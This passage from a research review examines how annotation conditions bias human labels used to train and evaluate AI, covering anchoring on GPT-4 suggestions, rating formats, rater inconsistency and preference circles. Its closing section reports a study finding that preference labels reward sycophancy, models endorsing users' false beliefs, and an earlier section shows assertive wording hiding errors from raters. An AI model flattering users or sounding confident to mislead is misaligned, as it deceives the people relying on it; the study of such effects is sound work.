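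In two yes-or-no tasks, b was negative, meaning workers were less likely to give an answer if they had just given it. One task asked whether a sentence followed from another, and the other asked which of two events happened first. If a reasonably accurate worker had a 50% chance of giving a certain answer after the opposite answer, the chance after the same answer was about 46% for the sentences and 36% for the events. Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end.

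When workers scored translations from 0 to 100, their scores were pulled towards the previous one. Among good workers the pull was slight, at 0.03 of a point for each point of the previous score. It shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item batch, seemingly because people were settling into the scale. Among workers whose scores were so poor that the project rejected them, the pull was about six times as strong and did not fade. There was no reliable effect when workers rated the emotions in headlines, perhaps because they gave six other ratings before returning to the same emotion.

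In the translation data, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers should have removed most of a random error, but it only reduced this gap to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the same order. Mathur and colleagues point out that this hardly matters for ranking translation systems, since each system's output follows good and bad items equally often. It matters more for training, where a model learns from the score of each individual item.

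### Screen layout and question order

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned raters to five versions of a labelling screen. They compared the labels that raters gave to the same 3,000 tweets in each version.

| Version of the task | Called hateful | Called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
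| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Raters could tick both boxes, but some may have felt that one tick was enough. The single screen also takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use it.

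The last two rows of the table are the closest these data come to a test of fatigue. Raters called 59.0% of tweets offensive when they answered the question about offensiveness in the first half of the session, and 54.4% when they answered it in the second half. The drop for hate speech was smaller, from 33.5% to 31.8%. But raters in the second half had just judged the same tweets on the other question, so context could explain the drops instead of fatigue.

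Nobody can yet predict which way a layout will shift the labels. Splitting the questions over two screens lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive from 40.0% to about 35% in an earlier experiment by the same group, but raised it by seven percentage points in the later one.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each version. They used BERT, a small language model that was a standard choice for such work, and tested the classifiers on 750 tweets held back from training. The differences in accuracy were modest. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, the classifiers for offensive language scored from 0.77 to 0.80 and those for hate speech from 0.68 to 0.70. Classifiers did no better on test labels from their own version than on those from other versions.

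Comparing the classifiers' predictions with one another is more revealing. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On offensive language, the majority labels from the four two-part versions agreed with one another at about 0.70 to 0.74. The classifiers trained on them agreed at 0.86 to 0.90, presumably because much of the disagreement was random and training averaged it out. The single-screen labels agreed with the rest at about 0.63 to 0.66, and the classifier trained on them agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75. Training removed far less of the difference associated with the single screen, as expected of a bias rather than random error. For hate speech, no version differed from the rest in this way.

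### Anchoring on an AI's suggestions

To save money, many projects have a language model propose a label and ask a person to check it. The proposed label could act as an anchor, as the number on the wheel of fortune did, but unlike that number, it is often right.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect labelling with 410 raters from Prolific. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccination. Raters marked which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of employers. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. A second saw a line of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 under each excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth saw the suggested themes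 already highlighted on the form.

A majority of raters chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 suggested when they had not seen the suggestions. Among raters who saw them, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. All five raters agreed on 8% of the suggestions in the unaided group and on 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Telling raters that the tags came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. Unaided raters took 54 seconds per excerpt. Raters with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, but they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers than unaided raters did.

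Part of the jump comes from the majority rule, which suppresses errors that raters make independently but can magnify an error they share. If each of five raters has a 45% chance of choosing a suggested theme unaided, the chance that at least three choose it is 41%. If the suggestion raises each rater's chance to 70%, the chance of a majority rises to 84%, so a 25-point shift in individual choices produces a 43-point shift in the pooled label. The real raters were unanimous more often than this simple example predicts, because some themes are more obvious than others, but the principle is the same.

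The suggestions also changed which personal motives for vaccination appeared common. Unaided raters found people basing their decision on data in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motive. When raters could see GPT-4's tags, they found it in 19, level with the second most common motive.

Anchoring is just as serious a problem for measuring AI, because researchers often treat the human majority's labels as the truth and score a model against them. They commonly use F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it found, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. Its own labels were the same in both calculations.

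The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Unaided raters agreed poorly with one another, and someone choosing among 20 themes may overlook one that a hint would bring to mind. But the hints probably did not just lead people to the right answer. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment using Meta's Llama 3.1 for the suggestions, and Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when measured against the raters who saw its suggestions. The two models' labels scored only 0.62 against each other, so each group of raters seems to have moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw.

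The practice continues in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a collection of hateful and harmless posts that combine text with a picture. Annotators saw a model's separate verdicts on the text and the picture before judging the two together. The team then discarded posts on which the annotators had no majority or the majority differed from the intended label. Agreement was 0.59 before this filtering and 0.94 after it, on a scale similar to alpha. No group labelled the posts without seeing the model's verdicts, so the study can't show how much those verdicts contributed to either figure.

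### Where suggestions had less effect

Some experiments found much weaker effects. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked nine specialists in medicine and teaching to read students' explanations of a diagnosis and mark each step of the reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Five of the specialists received suggestions from a mediocre model, and four did not.

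The five specialists accepted about 55% of the suggestions. Their markings agreed with the model's slightly more than those of the other four did, by about 0.1 on an alpha scale, but both groups used the categories in almost the same proportions. The five also agreed with the unaided specialists about as well as the unaided specialists agreed with each other. Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible, which is fair for the labels as a whole, though in medicine a small part of it persisted in rounds after the suggestions stopped. These specialists had already labelled hundreds of texts without help and had been told to accept only what they would have marked anyway. Either might explain why the suggestions influenced them less than the raters from Prolific, but no experiment has varied experience and instructions separately.

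In a study of German tweets about Covid restrictions, suggestions seemed to help. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, by Tilman Beck (not the Jacob Beck of the hate-speech work), Lee and colleagues (2021), divided 21 students into three groups. On test tweets that experts had labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those given suggestions by a fixed model and 83% for those whose model kept learning from their own answers. Students accepted about 70% of all suggestions, and the rate did not rise as they went on, so they do not seem to have started accepting them without thinking.

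But the suggestions on the test tweets were correct at least 94% of the time. A student who copied every one would have scored higher than all three groups, so the test cannot separate good judgement from anchoring. The researchers also removed one student who had accepted nearly every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet. This was a reasonable way to protect the quality of the data, but it excluded the clearest case of anchoring.

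To study anchoring properly, experimenters need to know which suggestions are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants each saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and decided whether the statement was correct. The experimenters had actually written the statements. The first three were all true for half the participants and all false for the rest. Four of the remaining seven were false.

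The experimenters expected the first three statements to set people's opinion of the AI, but those statements had no effect on later answers. This null result comes from a large sample, although participants could form a bad opinion of the AI only if they noticed its early mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference either.

Extra work did affect the answers. Some participants had to type in the correct value after marking a statement as wrong, and they reported fewer errors than those who could simply move on. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for other factors. The two groups made about as many mistakes, but the mistakes of the group with extra work leaned towards agreeing with the AI, a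 problem that an accuracy figure can hide in training data. A rater who must justify in writing each answer they flag as unsafe might likewise flag fewer answers.

People who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier also missed more of its errors. Participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. *Bias in the Loop* had no group without suggestions, so it cannot rule out that people would have made the same mistakes alone.

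### Strain that raters share

Unlike fatigue, which affects one rater at a time, bad working conditions can affect a whole workforce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work for long periods under stress or with disturbing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over those that give practical advice.

An example with invented numbers shows how much strain on raters could shift the labels. If raters produce 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, the overall share of labels favouring that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

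No one has tested this idea on raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that if the idea is right, the preference for comforting answers should grow with a rater's exposure to distressing material, and should appear on prompts about loss or crisis but hardly at all on neutral ones. Checking the link with exposure would require records of individual raters, which companies do not publish.

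### How large the effects are

Changes in percentages are hard to compare when they start from different levels, so the middle column below shows each change on the reward scale of the Bradley–Terry model, where a rise from 50% to 73% is a shift of 1.

| Condition | Shift | Do more raters remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiftieth place instead of first, hateful | 0.13 | Not if all see the same order |
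| Fiftieth place instead of first, offensive | 0.18 | Not if all see the same order |
| Same answer just before, order of events | 0.57 | Not if all see the same order |
| Most against least permissive layout, offensive | 0.30 | No |
| GPT-4's suggestion on screen, majority label | 1.9 to 2.3 | No |

The effects of position and layout are small for any single label and matter mainly for borderline tweets. Anchoring on a suggestion has a much larger effect, even after allowing for the majority rule. In the worked example with individual chances of 45% and 70%, the shift for a single rater is still about 1.0 in log-odds.

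Shuffling the order separately for each rater corrects for most of the influence of the previous item, but only partly for fatigue. It spreads the judgements made by tired raters evenly across tweets, but the overall share of tweets called hateful will still be too low. Shuffling doesn't correct for layout or suggestions, which affect everyone who uses the same screen.

Some of these effects should be weaker when raters choose between two AI answers than when they score single answers. A rater who has become lenient by the end of a session is lenient towards both answers, so the change largely cancels out in a comparison.

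## Experiments on people who judge AI answers

Developers prefer asking raters to choose between answers rather than score single answers, partly because a rater's general leniency cancels out in a comparison. In experiments with AI answers, the two formats often produce different labels, although much of the difference comes from ties and from ordinary disagreement between people.

### Scores and choices

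*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of scoring answers individually and judging them in pairs. It used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 chatbot. Thirteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers scored the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the pairs and either chose the better answer or called the two equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers pooled three of their judgements. They then converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 for answer 1 and a 4 for answer 2 counted as a preference for answer 1.

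| | Choosers: equal | Choosers: answer 1 | Choosers: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Scorers: answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Scorers: answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same two tasks.)

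Most of the disagreement between the formats involves a tie. For 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, so whether the pair yielded a preference label depended on the format. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Different people did the two tasks, so some of the gap must be ordinary disagreement between raters, and the paper's other figures suggest that such disagreement may account for most of it. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority choice of the other three, counting a tie on one side as half a match, and found 62.7% agreement. Counted the same way, scores and choices agree on 63% of pairs. The comparison is rough, because pooled judgements are steadier than one worker's, and two pooled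 sets of choices would probably agree on more than 63% of pairs. Still, the format probably has a much smaller effect than the 59% figure suggests.

The workers' explanations suggest how the format might affect their judgements. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was a short question with no blank. The other was a rambling story about an orange, which broke more of the rules. Two of three choosers preferred the story, and one of them found the short answer boring. Three scorers gave the story 2, 1 and 2 out of 7, mostly for breaking the rules, and gave the short answer 4, 4 and 5. The scorers seem to have checked each answer against the instruction, while the choosers seem to have picked the one they liked more. That would fit the gambling experiments, in which people used different procedures to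 set prices and to choose. But in a case described in the paper's abstract, scorers rewarded dense answers and choosers preferred accuracy, so the examples don't show a consistent pattern.

Scorers also have nothing to compare an answer with. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that people who see a text in isolation may not think of better alternatives and may rate it too highly. About 80% of the Alpaca answers scored above the middle of the scale, which may help explain why scorers produced more ties than choosers, who could see both answers.

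The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5 because human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. For each of 553 new instructions, they had Alpaca write 64 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

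| How people judged the results | Gain from reward model trained on scores | Gain from reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By scoring | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in win rate over a random Alpaca answer. A developer who tested the models with choices would conclude that choices make much better training data than scores, but one who tested them with scores would see almost no difference.

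Alpaca was a weak model even in 2023, and its answers averaged about 50 words. Raters who compare two long, competent answers from a current model face a different task, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them.

In a later experiment, described in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The students scored single answers from 1 to 5. At a different time, and in a new order, the same students saw these answers in pairs and chose one or neither.

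A student's scores and choices matched exactly for 60% of pairs, or 88% if a tie in only one of them counts as a match. The remaining 12% were contradictions, close to the 14% in the earlier experiment even though one person now gave both judgements. When two students both made choices, these matched exactly for 59% of pairs and contradicted each other for 19%. Measured by exact matches, changing the format affected the labels about as much as changing the rater. But no student did the same task twice, so some of the contradictions may come from people changing their minds rather than from the format.

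Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that raters agreed only slightly more on choices than on preferences derived from scores. Kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for derived preferences. This weakens a common argument for collecting choices, which is that raters find them easier and agree on them more.

The formats differed more in which items the students disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items that strongly divided the students in one format also did so in the other. With two judgements per item, the two sets of items would differ a good deal by chance alone. Even so, a developer who discards disputed items to clean up a dataset would discard mostly different ones depending on the format.

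### A new screen for experienced raters

The students and online workers in these experiments had little practice. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) studied six raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. Google paid them by the day, so they had no financial reason to rush.

On the old screen, the raters picked the best of five summaries of a web article. The researchers designed a new screen in consultation with the raters. On it, the raters ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked and could click on a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries. Each screen was used for 500 articles, and three raters judged each article.

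Average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. It recovered to 0.52 for the last 100 judgements, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the fall. The rest could come from the layout or from the harder task of ranking several summaries, because both changed at once. The study had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show which screen led to better choices.

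All six raters wrote that the highlighting was useful, but one of them never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the raters, as employees, felt obliged to praise the new tool. The raters' behaviour was more informative than their comments. Those who kept changing their top choice before submitting it were more likely to disagree with the others, so a record of these changes could help developers identify uncertain labels.

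### Confident wording

Raters' judgements also depend on how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and for others an instruction to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well.

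Raters from Prolific then marked the errors in each answer. They had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
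| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The raters' figure was more than half of the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth for assertive ones. Someone who relied on the raters would conclude that the assertive answers were the most accurate, when they were probably the least accurate. Raters also missed more misrepresentations of information from the prompt when the answer was assertive.

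Low pay per item may have contributed. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour. At those rates, a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The 300 answers covered five conditions, four with a hidden instruction and one without, so each figure is based on about 60 answers. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The researchers also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so they differed from the assertive ones in content as well as tone. A cleaner experiment would keep every claim the same and change only the phrasing, for example from "this may help" to "this helps". The main finding, that raters miss far more errors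 in assertive answers, is still hard to explain by content alone.

Complex vocabulary had no such effect. Raters reported factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language. The researchers also found more errors in the simple answers, so raters would have been right to trust the complex ones slightly more.

Raters may form an overall impression of an answer and let it influence their ratings of specific qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by sometimes showing an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true, and the raters had instructions to judge relevance and truth separately. They still rated these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory than the others.

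Another group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they thought important. A refusal lowered this score far more than a factual error did. When raters had just checked an answer for errors, their overall scores were more closely related to the errors. Asking about errors first thus changed what the overall score measured, as question order did in the older survey experiments.

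Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). This could mean that raters reward an assertive tone or that better answers sound more assertive. Length had a less consistent effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the text became repetitive. In the Alpaca experiment, chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

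### Swapped answers and raters' explanations

A developer who suspects that tone is swaying raters could ask them to explain their choices. Wu tested how reliable such explanations are by adapting the choice-blindness experiment that used photographs of faces. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from the Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. For four pairs per person, 200 in all, this was the answer they had just rejected. The page showed neither the other answer nor the letters A and B, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read.

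Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and Wu counts the other 182 (91%) as undetected. That figure probably overstates how often people were fooled. The page had no question about whether it was showing the right answer, so Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant objected unprompted. Nine people objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed at the time and taken it for a technical fault.

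The content of the justifications is more revealing than the detection rate.

| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and the participant chose an answer that explained the link with Venus. The substituted answer wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, but the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Such cases made up only about a fifth of the swaps. In a third of the swaps, participants looking at the substituted answer gave reasons that fitted their real choice, which suggests that they partly remembered it. These shares are approximate, because language models did the initial sorting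 and some justifications were hard to classify.

Like the experiment with faces, this one provides evidence about people's insight into their choices but little evidence about the choices themselves. The swap came after the participant had chosen and did not change the recorded label, so the 91% does not estimate how many preference labels are wrong. Nor is it a realistic error rate for Wu's separate experiment, which trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels.

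Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels for 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Two people who each pick the better answer two thirds of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would agree on 55.6% of pairs. The low agreement could therefore come from raters who are usually right, or from groups of raters who want different things.

In ordinary rating work, unlike in this experiment, raters often give no justification and many screens keep both answers visible. These differences could change the result. But a screen that misreports a rater's choice could still do some harm by influencing the rater's later labels, since false feedback affected people's later choices in earlier experiments with faces.

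### Circular choices

Even stable choices may not fit on a single reward scale if they form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes how to look for circles in one annotator's choices. The researcher finds sets of three items that the annotator has compared in all three possible pairs, and counts how many sets contain a circle. The method assumes that the annotator applies the same criteria throughout.

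The count needs a baseline, because mistakes also produce circles. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three choices are circular, so someone who clicks at random will produce a circle 25% of the time. Even a rater with a consistent ranking will produce some. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, 13% of sets will be circular by chance.

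Repeated judgements can separate these accidents from real circular preferences, because a person who holds a circular preference should tend to repeat it. *Testing Transitivity* reports such an analysis of a 2018 laboratory experiment in which 100 people answered 33 choice problems twice. It estimated that 11% of the preference patterns matched a circle predicted by one theory of choice and that about 18% ran in the opposite direction. These figures don't show how often raters would produce circles when judging chatbot answers, because they come from choice problems used to test theories of decision-making.

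Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often individual people who judge AI answers prefer in circles, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The usual ways of collecting labels make this difficult to measure. The raters for InstructGPT ranked several answers at once, and neither a ranking nor a set of scores can contain a circle. When raters compare answers in pairs, the same person often doesn't see all three pairs.

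Large datasets do not necessarily show whether people's preferences form circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but tested only AI judges for circles. Most of the human labels come from discussion sites such as Reddit. For these, a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Labels based on such scores can't form a circle, whatever the readers preferred.

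Language models, by contrast, have shown circular preferences in direct tests. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more of them than random error could explain, and proposed that a model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Combining the choices of a group of people can likewise produce circular preferences, even if no individual has them.

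Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help after failing an exam. Answer A is comforting, B is a study plan and C is a blunt assessment of what went wrong. A third of raters rank them A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The professor who chose between three meeting places had the same rates, so we cannot tell from pooled labels whether a circular preference comes from different people or from one person in different circumstances.

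*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a circle of this kind, known as the Condorcet paradox, to show that the learned reward can depend on which pairs a developer collects. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers equal rewards. If they compare only A with B and B with C, it puts A above B and B above C, with a gap of 0.69 each time. The gap between A and C is then 1.39, so the model would predict that A wins 80% of comparisons with C, when A would actually win only 33%.

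## Audits of preference data already collected

An audit uses labels that developers have already gathered for training, whereas an experiment on raters needs new ones. It can show how often raters contradict themselves and which features of an answer, such as its length, predict that raters will choose it. Audits can cover tens of thousands of real comparisons, but nobody assigned the features at random. If the chosen answers are longer, raters may like length, or the longer answers may have contained more of what the user needed.

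### Raters who contradict themselves

Few datasets allow a check on consistency, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a partial check. For PRISM, people from many countries talked to 21 chatbots and scored the answers out of 100. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from Prolific scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful 150 requests to an AI were.

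Ghafouri and colleagues found comparable items using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They kept pairs scored by the same person that passed a similarity cut-off (0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum). They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

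Some of the contradictions are extreme. One PRISM rater saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about the rules of geocaching. PluriHarms includes two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power by tampering with its boron, which absorbs neutrons. The first mentioned ignoring alarms, and the second suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

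The overall rates are weaker evidence than these cases suggest. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so the rater may have been right to score them differently. A wider pool of PRISM pairs, at the same similarity cut-off, gave a rate of 54.9%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable.

The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. One of the researchers judged from the wording that in four of the seven, one request was worse and deserved a higher score. In one pair, for example, one request asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked how to win the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater had scored the worse request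 more than 15 points higher.

Even someone with a settled opinion will sometimes give the same item two scores that differ by at least 15 points. If their scores vary around their real view with a standard deviation of 10 points, this will happen 29% of the time.

The clearest evidence comes from the three pairs of requests that the researcher judged equivalent.

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 |
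|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many raters gave very different scores to the two wordings, but the differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out, as random error does. For the reactor, the average scores differed by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove that gap. Either the wording biased the raters, or they saw a real difference between the requests that the researcher did not.

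To find the causes of the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted by hand the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 (57%) to non-attitudes, including the scores for the greeting, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the question. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

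The 57% describes only these 44 cases, which the researchers picked because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They did not sort the repeats on which raters agreed with themselves, so the figure does not estimate how many labels are non-attitudes. The sorting was also partly circular. The researchers classed a contradiction as a non-attitude mainly because they could imagine no real preference about the content, and they classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk this way. PRISM raters often saw several chatbots' answers together, so a rater with a real preference might have scored the greeting 10 beside livelier replies and 100 beside worse ones.

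### Consistent raters and strict raters

The paper's most consequential claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency differently. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the same rater's scores in random groups of that size}}$$

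The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers concluded that inconsistent raters are also more permissive, and that counting everyone equally therefore makes the pooled verdict too lenient.

They then drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. They do not state how they reached 18.6%, which is close to the two counts added together (28 of 150). Some verdicts would change with any smaller group of raters, because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline requests.

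The ratio is also a doubtful measure of self-contradiction. Each theme contains mild and serious requests, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a high variance. Strict raters also appear more consistent because the scale stops at 100. Suppose a lenient rater scores five requests 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. A rater who perceives the same differences but is 40 points stricter would have to enter 60, 75, 90, 100 and 100, because the last two scores would otherwise be 105 and 120. The strict rater's scores then have a variance of 240, against 450 for the lenient one. Dividing by the variance in random groups corrects for this only partly, since those groups also contain harmless requests that score far below the ceiling. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from the scale.

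Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's ratio, so developers could not screen out inconsistent people in advance. These findings make it unlikely that a few bad raters caused the problem, but a generally careful person can still stop paying attention when scoring a greeting.

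Another objection is that better statistics could account for the errors, for example by giving each rater a separate rationality coefficient. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that such a model treats every contradiction as the same kind of noise, although non-attitudes, constructed preferences and confusing screens need different remedies. They add that the errors tend towards permissiveness, which a symmetric noise model cannot represent. The argument about remedies is stronger, because the claim about permissiveness depends on the link between consistency and severity.

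### Agreement with the user

A contradiction shows that a label is unreliable, but not what swayed the rater. To find that out, auditors compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) does this for 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. It tests whether the labels reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false.

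GPT-4 read each pair and recorded which answer was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features in all. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted weights α to the formula

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\varphi_1 + \alpha_2\varphi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\varphi_{23})}}$$

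This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward gap. Each weight measures how much a feature matters when the other features are equal.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (72%). A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%), which is a reward gap of 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

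The formula included truthfulness, so the result does not merely reflect users being right most of the time. But this control is limited by GPT-4's ability to recognise the truth. The features also included conciseness and thoroughness, but not word count.

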